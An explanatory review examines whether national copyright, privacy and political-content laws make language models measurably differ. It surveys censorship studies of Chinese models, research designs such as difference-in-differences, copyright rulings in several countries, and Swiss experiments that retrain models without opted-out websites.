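# Do National Copyright, Privacy and Content Laws Make AI Models Differ?

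## How a national law could change a model, and how one would tell

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. People use it to answer questions, draft documents or write code. Countries differ in what they allow developers to train a model on and what they allow it to produce. Copyright law limits whose writing a developer may copy, privacy law limits the use of personal details, and content rules forbid certain outputs. A data rule is any law or regulation of these kinds that limits what a model may learn from or produce. The question is whether data rules make models from different countries measurably different in what they can do, what they refuse and which values they express.

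Differences between models are easy to show. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed protests in 1989. R1 apologized and refused. The researchers then collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 answers with either a refusal or a stock passage praising China's position. They excluded every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful, so ordinary safety caution does not explain these responses.

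It is harder to tell how much of this is due to Chinese law. DeepSeek and its American competitors work under different laws, but they also collect different text, serve different customers and make their own decisions about what a chatbot should discuss.

### Where a rule enters the making of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect text, largely from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good replies and reward the outputs they want, which shapes how it answers and what it refuses. Finally, they build a service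 around the model, with a chat window, web access and often a filter that blocks some questions or answers.

Copyright rules mostly affect which data developers collect. One example is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built in the open. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers used only permissively licensed sources and respected opt-outs, which are notices from rights holders that their material may not be used for training. They found these opt-outs in robots.txt, a file on a website that tells automated crawlers which pages they may not collect. They also applied the opt-outs retroactively, so if a website blocks AI crawlers today, its pages are removed from older copies of the web too. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, this filter removed more text in English than in other languages, so a copyright rule could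 affect a model's abilities more in some languages than in others. Copyright also affects training itself. The Apertus team adjusted pretraining to keep the model from memorising passages word for word.

Privacy rules affect filtering, the stage at which the same team removed personal information. They can also restrict a service without changing the model. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers during Italy's ChatGPT ban, recounts that OpenAI cut off users in Italy when the country imposed the ban on privacy grounds in March 2023. The model continued to work as before everywhere else.

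Content rules can take effect at any stage. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, China's 2023 rules extend from the lawfulness of training data to screening and retraining. Some of the resulting restrictions are in the online service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service sometimes responded to politically sensitive topics with only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Other restrictions are in the weights, the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Naseh and colleagues found R1's refusals in the downloadable version as well as in the online chatbot. R1 is an open-weight model, which means people can run it outside the developer's own service, so a restriction in its weights also affects users in countries that have no such rule.

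A law can even affect models whose developers it does not bind. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left material on protests and other collective action largely missing from the Chinese internet. A developer in California who trains on that text is therefore using data with the same gaps as a developer in Hangzhou.

### What a natural experiment needs

Because researchers cannot randomly assign laws to countries, they look for natural experiments, in which an event outside their control, such as a new law, exposes some cases to a change but not other, similar ones. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Scotland, which set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions there with trends in England,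 which had no such policy.

In a randomised trial, the researcher knows each case's chance of receiving the treatment. Titiunik (2020) argues in *Natural Experiments* that nobody knows this chance in a natural experiment, and she therefore classes natural experiments as a kind of observational study, fundamentally different from a trial. This matters for AI laws because governments don't pass them at random. A government that restricts chatbots has probably restricted newspapers too, which could also change a model because newspapers are training data.

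A data rule can serve as a natural experiment only if developers obey it, and only where it applies. If firms ignore a copyright statute, their models will show no effect, and we can't learn what compliance would have done. If a company adapts the one model it sells worldwide to the strictest country's law, users elsewhere get the altered model too, so comparing countries won't reveal the law's effect.

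The comparison group should be one that would otherwise have behaved like the affected group. *Beyond Code* compared Italian developers with developers in France and Portugal, which are close to Italy in geography, economy and regulation, but acknowledged that the users might still differ in ways that bias the result.

The outcome a study measures also matters. Both *Beyond Code* and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), another study of the Italian ban, measured activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That is evidence about people who lost a tool, not about the tool itself. Studies of models often count refusals, meaning replies that openly decline a request, but models can also withhold information less openly. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) separates open refusals and error messages from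 answers that quietly leave out or play down key facts. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also examines deflection, in which a reply withholds the requested help without saying so, for example by pointing to official channels. It found that deflections made up 23% of Chinese-developed models' answers to political requests in Chinese, against 2% in English. Counting refusals alone would therefore have made these models seem more forthcoming in Chinese than they are.

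### What else differs between countries

A confounder is something other than the law that differs between countries and could explain a difference between their models. Language is the most obvious one. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measured how often models that take both images and text give answers that follow the state's framing. Chinese models did so in 18.7% of answers to Chinese prompts and 7.1% of answers to English ones, while the figures for other models were 6.4% and 1.6%. Testing Chinese models in Chinese and the others in English would give a gap of 17.1 percentage points, whereas testing both in English gives a gap of 5.5. The language of the prompt matters about as much as the origin of the model, and the two effects add to each other.

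Developers also differ in money and hardware. One with less computing power may release a model that gives short or wrong answers because it lacks the information, and a wrong answer about a dissident looks much like censorship. Firms also build for their customers, and Pan and Xu note that Chinese users may want different functions or care less about privacy.

Company policy can matter a great deal even under a single law. Pan and Xu asked three Chinese models the same questions in Chinese, and refusal rates ranged from 32% to 60%, although all three were released after the 2023 rules and their makers were subject to the same rules. Release dates also complicate comparisons, because a 2025 model reflects two more years of engineering than a 2023 model, regardless of where each was made.

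Firms also learn from each other's models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a Chinese model was trained on an American model's outputs, it probably picked up some of that model's behavior, and a comparison of the two will understate any effect of the laws. Restrictions can spread the same way. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models treat Taiwan's status, reports that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carries over to models distilled from it.

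### The available designs, from weakest to strongest

Craig and colleagues rightly warn against generic hierarchies of study design, since a well-run study with a weak design can give better evidence than a botched study with a strong one. The order below ranks designs only by how well they can tie a difference between models to a cause.

Comparing models from different countries at one moment proves least. It establishes that a difference exists and leaves every confounder in place.

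Comparing models before and after a law is somewhat better, because much about a country stays the same from one year to the next. But each new version of a model changes in many ways, and firms that see a law coming may adjust early, which makes the earlier models a less reliable baseline. Pan and Xu had one Chinese model from before the 2023 rules, and it refused least of the four. They don't draw a strong conclusion from this, because the model also had academic origins. A comparison group from a country without the law helps account for general trends in the industry, but not for differences specific to one model, such as its origins.

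A company sometimes offers the same model in two markets. If the weights are identical, any difference in how it behaves must come from the service around the model, not from training data, computing power or post-training. This comparison cannot detect the law's earlier effects on training, because a restriction in the weights would appear equally in both markets.

Minimal pairs go further by keeping the service fixed too. A minimal pair is two requests that are identical except for one element, such as the country named. Liu and colleagues asked Kimi, a Chinese model, for help organising a lawful petition. For a Canadian city it supplied a practical plan; for Chinese cities it declined and pointed to officially approved channels. Nothing about the model's general caution can explain that, because the model is the same both times. The pair does have to differ in one thing only. In the main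 comparison of *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in requests that would shift power between countries, the user's country and the target's country changed together, and the researchers needed a further analysis to separate them. (Models refused more when either one was China.)

A minimal pair proves that the model reacts to the country, but not that a law caused this. No Chinese regulator had approved the American models that Liu and colleagues tested, yet those models refused 23% of requests set in China and none of the same requests set in a foreign democracy.

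The strongest design is the retraining experiment, in which researchers train two models that are identical except that one lacks some of the training data, then compare their scores. If the scores differ by more than chance, the researchers can attribute the difference to the data. Such an experiment can show what happens when a developer leaves out newspapers, for example, but researchers still need separate evidence that the law makes developers leave them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers run these experiments on far smaller models and have to argue that the results also apply to leading systems.

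### A worked example of difference-in-differences

When researchers can't retrain a model, they can still remove some of the confounding, usually with difference-in-differences. This method takes the gap between two groups in one condition and subtracts the gap between them in a comparison condition. Suppose country A restricts political content and country B does not, and researchers put sensitive and ordinary questions to models from both. The numbers in this example are invented.

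| | Refusals, sensitive questions | Refusals, ordinary questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from country A | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Models from country B | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

A's models refuse 40% of sensitive questions and B's refuse 10%, a gap of 30 points. But A's models also refuse more of the ordinary questions, 10% compared with 5%, which suggests that they are a little more cautious about everything. Subtracting this 5-point gap leaves (40 − 10) − (10 − 5) = 25 points.

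The 25 points measure the law's effect only if, without the law, the refusal rate of A's models would have risen by 5 points from ordinary to sensitive questions, as B's did, to reach 15%. The standard version of this method compares two groups before and after a change, and assumes that without the change both would have moved by the same amount on average. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) calls this assumption parallel trends. Here, ordinary and sensitive questions take the place of before and after.

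That can fail in several ways. Something besides the law may particularly affect answers to sensitive questions. For example, if customers in A dislike political talk from a chatbot, firms there might avoid it even without a law, and the ordinary questions would not reveal this.

The estimate also depends on the choice of scale, as Roth and colleagues stress. B's refusals rise from 5% on ordinary questions to 10% on sensitive ones, which is both a 5-point increase and a doubling. If A's refusals would also have doubled without the law, from 10% to 20%, then the law's effect is 20 points instead of 25. Nothing in the table favors either estimate.

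Alternatively, the law may have affected answers to the harmless questions too. Suppose that nervous firms in A began refusing some of these, and that without the law their models would have matched B's on both kinds of question. The true effect on sensitive questions is then 30 points, and the method wrongly subtracts 5 points that the law also caused. Part of the effect is also hidden if B's developers make their models more cautious in order to sell in A.

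Finally, there may be too few models. Asking each model ten thousand questions gives a precise figure for that model, but the law varies by country and the sample is still a handful of firms. Liu and colleagues ran a calculation of this form with four Chinese and four American models, using 58 matched pairs of political and non-political harmful requests, and found a gap of 18.4 points. To see whether chance could produce that result, they tried all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese", and 17 gave a gap at least as large. Dropping two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, reduced the estimate to −0.9 points.

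## Copyright law and what developers actually train on

To train a language model, a developer downloads and stores copies of web pages, books and computer code. Copyright ordinarily gives authors control over copies of their work, so whether the developer needs permission depends on the exceptions in each country's law. The table shows the rules in late 2026 for companies training commercial models.

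| Jurisdiction | Can the company copy protected works without a licence? | Can owners opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case | No statutory opt-out |
| European Union | Yes, with lawful access (Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive) | Yes |
| Japan | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms owners' interests (Article 30-4) | No statutory opt-out |
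| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access (section 244) | No, not even by contract |
| United Kingdom | No, the exception covers only non-commercial research | Not needed |
| China | No specific exception, and the 2023 AI rules require lawful sources | No statutory opt-out |

Japan's Article 30-4, in force since 2019, permits uses of a work whose purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings it expresses. A company may therefore run a novel through a computer to extract statistical patterns without asking the novelist, but it may not copy a database that the owner sells for that kind of analysis. Singapore's section 244, part of a 2021 statute, covers "computational data analysis". *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, describes the Asian rules as giving near-unrestricted access to data.

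US copyright law has no rule written specifically for AI training, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence under which judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Whether training qualifies was still unsettled in early November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Two district courts sided with developers in June 2025, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both rulings depended on the facts before the court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a court approved the deal in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).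 In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool. The decision came on 29 September 2026, five years after Ross shut down its service. The case concerned 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of legal points written by Thomson Reuters' editors. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, stresses that Ross meant to compete with the company whose text it used. Mills probably reads the ruling too broadly in taking it to mean that fair use fails wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May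 Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

### The European exceptions in court

The EU directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 3 covers research organisations and heritage institutions working for scientific purposes, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, unless the owners have reserved their rights. The directive predates ChatGPT, and lawyers have disagreed about whether "mining" includes training a language model.

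*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complained that Google's chatbot Gemini had reproduced its articles. Its one example was a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The court's adviser on the case, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, told the judges to set aside the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained on these articles. He still answered them, concluding that training is generally lawful under the mining exception, according to the press release on his opinion (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*). The opinion does not bind the judges, who have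 not yet ruled.

Szpunar attached two conditions, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Robots.txt qualifies, and a sentence in a website's terms of use may too if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

That last point had already come up in Germany. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that had used his pictures to build AI training datasets. In September 2024 the regional court dismissed his claim under the research exception without ruling on Article 4, according to the law firm Revera. An appeals court upheld the result in December 2025 and applied Article 4 as well. The photo agency's website banned automated copying, but in ordinary English, which the court did not consider machine-readable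 by the technical standards of 2021. Keller (2025), in *LAION Round 2*, took the case as a sign of how little progress Europe had made on opt-outs. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar, a ban worded this way could be binding on a crawl from 2026 but not on one from 2021.

Courts also disagree about whether a trained model contains copies. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs, and the court held that the model therefore contained copies, which the mining exception did not cover. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had decided nearly the opposite, holding that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on.

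### Why the differences may not reach the training data

Copyright law allows a company in Tokyo to train on an article that a company in Paris must leave out, but their datasets probably don't differ in this way.

One reason is that developers everywhere start from much the same text. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, publishes large copies of the web that anyone can download. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 30 had used it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek extracted its mathematics dataset of 120 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. Developers in the United States and China have also used pirate libraries. The judge in *Bartz* found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and DeepSeek's paper on its image-reading model DeepSeek-VL lists about a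 million e-books from the pirate site Anna's Archive.

The datasets differ in other ways. DeepSeek reported that its V2 training data contained about 12% more Chinese than English, a mix American developers would be unlikely to choose. This difference reflects the company's customers and the language of its staff, and has little to do with copyright law.

Opt-outs do not follow national borders either. When a Madrid newspaper disallows a crawler in robots.txt, the rule applies whether the crawler's owner is in Paris, Tokyo or San Francisco. Magdalena Serafin, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the file works only if crawler operators choose to comply. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training. If they honour it everywhere, publishers in countries with no legal opt-out will have much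 the same protection against these firms as publishers in countries with one.

Some European publishers may not be using their right to opt out of training. Szpunar acknowledged that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them can affect how a site appears in search results. Schrepel (2026) argues in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that this leaves publishers with no good way to refuse, since search brings them most of their readers. Google offers a separate setting, Google-Extended, for opting out of training, but publishers have to know about it and its equivalents at other companies.

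Timing weakens the law's influence further. LAION gathered its pictures in 2021, and the appeal ruling came four years later. By the time a court decides, the developer has usually replaced the model in dispute. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files, but not the models it had trained. Even when the law changes how a developer obtains books, it may not change what the model learns, because a purchased copy contains the same words as a pirated one. Before the lawsuit, Anthropic had begun buying millions of printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning them, which the judge held was lawful.

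A company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. In the London case, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. The EU tried to close this gap with the AI Act, a separate law from the copyright directive. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Serafin explains that this duty applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it did the training. The judgment may not settle whether EU copyright law itself covers training abroad, because that is one of the questions Szpunar classed as hypothetical.

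If the Act works, American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe will also follow the European opt-out rule, which makes it harder to compare countries.

### What outsiders can find out about the data

The AI Act also requires each provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2025) criticises this requirement as vague. A copyright owner cannot tell from a label such as "web crawl" whether a particular site is in the data, while a detailed list might give away trade secrets. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template that asks providers to list the top 10% of web domains by volume of text collected, with a shorter list for small companies. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

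Such a list can show that a developer used a newspaper's website, but not that the developer left out another because of an opt-out, since that domain may have fallen below the threshold. Developers disclose little beyond what the law requires. In December 2025, large developers averaged about 41 points out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, and training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least. The Swiss developers of Apertus are an exception, having published how they applied opt-outs.

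Researchers can also audit a model by testing its outputs. Scharrenberg and Sun cite an experiment in which Meta's Llama 3.1 reproduced entire chapters of copyrighted novels, including *Harry Potter*, almost word for word. Researchers can instead compare how well a model answers questions about different books. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, cites work by Jia and Nagaraj, who found systematically better answers about copyrighted books in the training data than about those outside it.

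A model that recites a chapter in these audits has almost certainly trained on it, but a model that fails to recite the chapter may have trained on it without memorising it. Scharrenberg and Sun note that even well-intentioned developers often cannot prove that a given work was not in the training data. To show that copyright law makes datasets differ, a researcher would need to establish that a work is missing from the training data of one country's models and that the law is the reason.

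### What economists expect from different copyright regimes

Economists lack good data on what developers leave out, so they have modelled what the rules should do. Peukert compares four regimes. Under an exception, developers may use everything and pay nothing. An exception with opt-out also lets owners withdraw their works, as in Article 4. In a licensing market, developers may use only what owners have agreed to license. Under a statutory licence, developers may use everything but pay a royalty that a public authority sets.

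The value of an AI system to its users, A, depends on how much text it can learn from and how fresh that text is:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share that developers may use. The exponent γ measures the damage from gaps in coverage. If it is above 1, losing part of the stock does more than proportional damage, because the remaining text is less representative. The freshness term μ compares the flow of new works with the flow needed to replace outdated ones. It is at most 1, and m determines how much a shortage of new works matters. A royalty raises prices for users, but it also pays for new works and so can bring μ back up to 1.

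Peukert took parameter values from earlier research where possible and calculated total welfare, meaning the combined gains of users, AI companies and creators after costs.

| Regime | Works available for training | Payment to creators | Welfare per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Royalty set by an authority | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | Licensed works only | Negotiated | $84.6 billion |
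| Exception | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | All except withdrawn works | None | $73.9 billion |

The EU's present rule ranks last because it reduces the stock of works available for training without funding new ones. Under the statutory licence, nearly all the gain, $96.7 billion, goes to users. Creators receive about $2.2 billion in royalties, but the cost of producing the additional works leaves them only $3 million. They would keep $32.2 billion in the licensing market, so they have reason to prefer it even though total welfare is lower.

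The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that unpaid creators produce less. Peukert cites four studies of stock-photo platforms that found declines of about 20% in new material after the arrival of AI or the use of pictures for training, though none could establish why. These findings may not apply to newspapers and novels. The model also treats technical progress as given. The best royalty can fall close to zero when administration is expensive or competition between AI companies is weak. Peukert describes the figures as stylised illustrations, not policy advice.

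The model gives a rough idea of how much opt-outs might affect capability. With no royalty, welfare rises with the square of A, the value of the AI system, so the drop from $79.8 billion to $73.9 billion implies that opt-outs lower A by about 4%. This figure is based on assumptions about how many owners opt out and how much their absence matters, not on tests of an AI model. Swiss retraining experiments have measured the effect of opt-outs directly, and Norway has tested the value of books and newspapers as part of its debate about compensation.

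In Biga's central scenario, an unrestricted mining exception would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035, and the opt-out rule preserves €942 billion of this compared with requiring developers to license everything. Biga therefore prefers opt-outs to licensing, whereas Peukert's model puts licensing ahead. They differ mainly because Biga emphasises the cost of negotiating with millions of owners, any of whom can refuse, while Peukert emphasises the loss of new works if nobody pays for them.

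### The argument about national industries

Developers often argue that strict copyright rules hurt the country that adopts them. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the race for AI would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones lost fair use. Biga similarly argues that strict rules in Europe will drive AI companies to more permissive countries, since they can move easily, and that a country that restricts access gives up the chance of models that understand its own language and culture. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns of a different risk, that a rash judgment in the Google case could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals supply the AI.

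Peukert reports that research output, patents and new ventures grow about 0.5% faster in countries whose copyright law allows data mining or something similar. Copyright law may not be the cause, because the underlying studies could control only for factors such as population, wealth, the rule of law and research spending, and countries that allow data mining probably favour technology companies in other ways too. These outcomes also don't measure what models can do, so more patents in Singapore would not show that a Singaporean model has abilities a French one lacks.

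If the relocation argument is correct, differences between models should be hard to find. A company that moves from Paris to Tokyo to escape an opt-out rule takes its engineers and money with it, and it can still sell its model in France. The law would then have changed where the company trains its models, but users in both countries could have the same model.

### Is there a usable pair of countries?

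The United States and the EU are probably the worst pair to compare, though the most obvious. Their leading developers differ greatly in computing power, and American companies that sell in Europe must also meet the AI Act's copyright duty. American law is also too unsettled to serve as the permissive case, since a developer there might leave a newspaper out of its training data for fear of a lawsuit.

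China and the United States differ more in their content rules than in how strictly their developers have kept copyrighted text out of training. Developers in both countries have used pirate libraries. Any gap in ability between their models would also reflect differences in chips, language and distillation.

Japan and the EU offer the clearest legal contrast, because the EU has a statutory opt-out and Japan does not, but suitable models are hard to find. Many Japanese developers start with a foreign open-weight model and continue training it on Japanese text. The Swallow models from Tokyo, for example, build on Meta's Llama. Singapore's SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages have likewise used Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen as starting points. Such models learned mostly from data that a foreign company selected under foreign law. A few Japanese groups, such as the research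 consortium LLM-jp, do train from scratch, but comparing one of their models with a European model would still not separate the effect of the opt-out from differences in language, budget and engineering.

Apertus cannot stand in for a comparison between countries. Its developers respected opt-outs more strictly than most, but Switzerland is not in the EU, and developers in any country could have adopted the same policy. Comparing these pairs cannot isolate the effect of copyright law on capability. That would require an experiment that retrains a model without the works whose owners have opted out.

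## Swiss experiments on leaving out websites that refuse crawlers

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025), a study from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, compared small language models trained with and without data from websites that refuse AI crawlers. The models did about equally well on general knowledge, but leaving the sites out may have lowered scores in medicine.

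### How many websites refuse

Websites began blocking AI companies in large numbers only recently. Fan and colleagues examined monthly copies of the robots.txt files of about 20 large sites from January 2016 to March 2025. The crawler of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, appeared in these files as early as 2021. Blocking increased sharply in mid-2023, when sites started to block OpenAI's crawler, and by mid-2024 they were also blocking several other large companies.

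Refusals still affect a modest share of the text. Obeying robots.txt would have removed 5 to 7% of the text in three widely used web datasets in April 2024, and 8% of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl, in January 2025. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they come from different datasets. The sites that refuse crawlers are not typical of the web. Those that had the most pages removed mainly cover news, science and health, and include the *New York Times*, the BBC, WebMD and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

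### Training the same model twice

Like the Apertus team, Fan and colleagues applied opt-outs retroactively, using the robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025. Common Crawl follows the file in place when it visits a site, so its archive still holds pages from sites that have since blocked crawlers. Retroactive filtering therefore removes more pages than obeying each file at the time of the crawl would. Filtering barely changed the mix of subjects, leaving slightly fewer news and science pages and slightly more personal blogs.

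The researchers then trained one model on the full collection and another on the filtered one. Both had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights, and both were trained with the same settings on 100 billion tokens, but the filtered model's text included nothing from sites that had opted out. The data compliance gap is the full model's score minus the filtered model's score, so a positive gap means that respecting opt-outs lowered the score.

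| Test | All crawled text | Opted-out sites removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | −0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 34.1 | 32.8 | +1.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 52.2 | 57.5 | −5.3 |
| Average without Winogrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | +0.3 |

The filtered model came out slightly ahead on average, but only because of Winogrande. Without that test the gap changes sign.

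A third model suggests how much scores vary by chance. For this one, the researchers also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of what remained, to test the effect of every newspaper opting out. Its reported average was 42.6. It scored 35.1 on ARC-Challenge, which was 2.3 points higher than the model that had kept those newspapers. Removing newspapers is unlikely to teach a model school science, so this difference is probably noise. If individual test scores vary by about 2 points at random, an average of ten varies by roughly 2/√10, or 0.6 points. A gap of 0.3 is well within that. The experiment rules out a large loss of general knowledge, but it could easily have missed a loss of half a point.

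### Where a loss did appear

Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by type. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims that people had written to fool a language model. The researchers suggest that scientific and medical sites contain many tables and that newspapers help a model resist false claims. They tested neither explanation.

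The result for newspapers was more surprising, because even the model trained without the 1,158 publishers did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where news should help most.

For medicine, the researchers used a method that needed less compute. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on another 100 billion, adding opted-out pages from one field at a time. The second column of scores comes from Pinocchio's questions on public health and science.

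| Text in the last stretch of training | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Health and science facts |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered text only | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| With opted-out news sites | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| With opted-out maths and science sites | 61.6 | 45.6 |
| With opted-out medical sites | 63.0 | 46.9 |

The gap on PubMedQA is 63.0 − 61.4 = 1.6 points. News and maths pages should make little difference to biomedical questions, so the spread among the first three rows shows roughly how much scores vary by chance. That spread is only 0.4 points, a quarter of the gap. On the second test, the gap is 2.4 points and the other rows span 1.1 points.

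This evidence is suggestive at best. PubMedQA's standard test set has 500 questions, so a gain of 1.6 points means eight more correct answers. In the same comparison on a model trained on 100 billion tokens in total, adding the medical sites lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4 points. The medical sites also supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from maths and science, so medicine may stand out partly because more medical text was added back.

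### What the models remembered of the *New York Times*

Opt-outs are meant to protect publishers, so the researchers checked whether the filtered model copied less. They gave each model the openings of 12,800 sampled *New York Times* articles and compared its continuations with the originals. With 256-token openings, the filtered model's longest exact match was on average 8% shorter than the other model's. Neither copied much, which is normal for models this small.

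Fan and colleagues conclude that the filtered model also lost knowledge from the articles. It scored 27.5% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about them, against 28.9% for the model trained on everything. Guessing would give 25%, and a difference of 14 questions could easily be chance. A filtered model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, seventeen times as many, scored 30.2%, so the extra training more than made up for leaving out the *Times* website.

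### Why the effect is small, and why it may not stay small

A filtered collection can still contain copies of articles from the websites it leaves out. The researchers searched both collections for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a *New York Times* page. Such documents made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. Some of it came from articles that people had reposted on personal blogs, which don't block crawlers. About nine-tenths of the overlap remained for the health news site Medical Xpress, which often carries press releases and agency reports that other sites also publish.

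The EU's opt-out rule has the same weakness when publishers rely on robots.txt, because the file applies only to their own site and not to copies of their work elsewhere. A rule that covered every copy of an article would remove more text and might reduce model performance more. English text also has an unusually large number of copies online. There are far fewer in Norwegian, the language in which other researchers have tested the value of newspapers and books as training data.

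The conclusion holds for the opt-outs as they stood in January 2025. Fan and colleagues think many small publishers now make up for the large ones that have left. They could no longer do so if they opted out too. The test without news publishers covers only part of this scenario, because blogs and other sites that repeat the news stayed in the training data.

The small size of the models is a bigger limitation. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five possible answers, the main models scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, about what guessing would give. A test that is too hard for both models will show no gap between them, whatever their training data. The researchers also say they could not properly measure the effect on maths and science, because their models were too weak for questions that require reasoning. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, answered 89.8% of the questions about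 *Times* articles without seeing the articles. Large models learn far more detail from rare sources than small ones do, so removing those sources may affect them more.

### A stricter rule: only openly licensed text

Under an opt-out rule, developers can use everything that owners have not withdrawn. A company that needed permission for every text and bought no licences would have much less, because it could use only works that are out of copyright and works whose owners let anyone reuse them for any purpose. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, American government documents, court decisions, computer code, wikis and books from before 1929. It excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation.

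To test the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on Comma, a cleaned and reweighted version of the Common Pile, beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web dataset with no licence requirement, did better than the Comma model on most tests. The Comma model was ahead on school science and exam questions but clearly behind on three tests of everyday common sense. They point out that training on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport helps on one of those three tests, and that the Common Pile has little such text.

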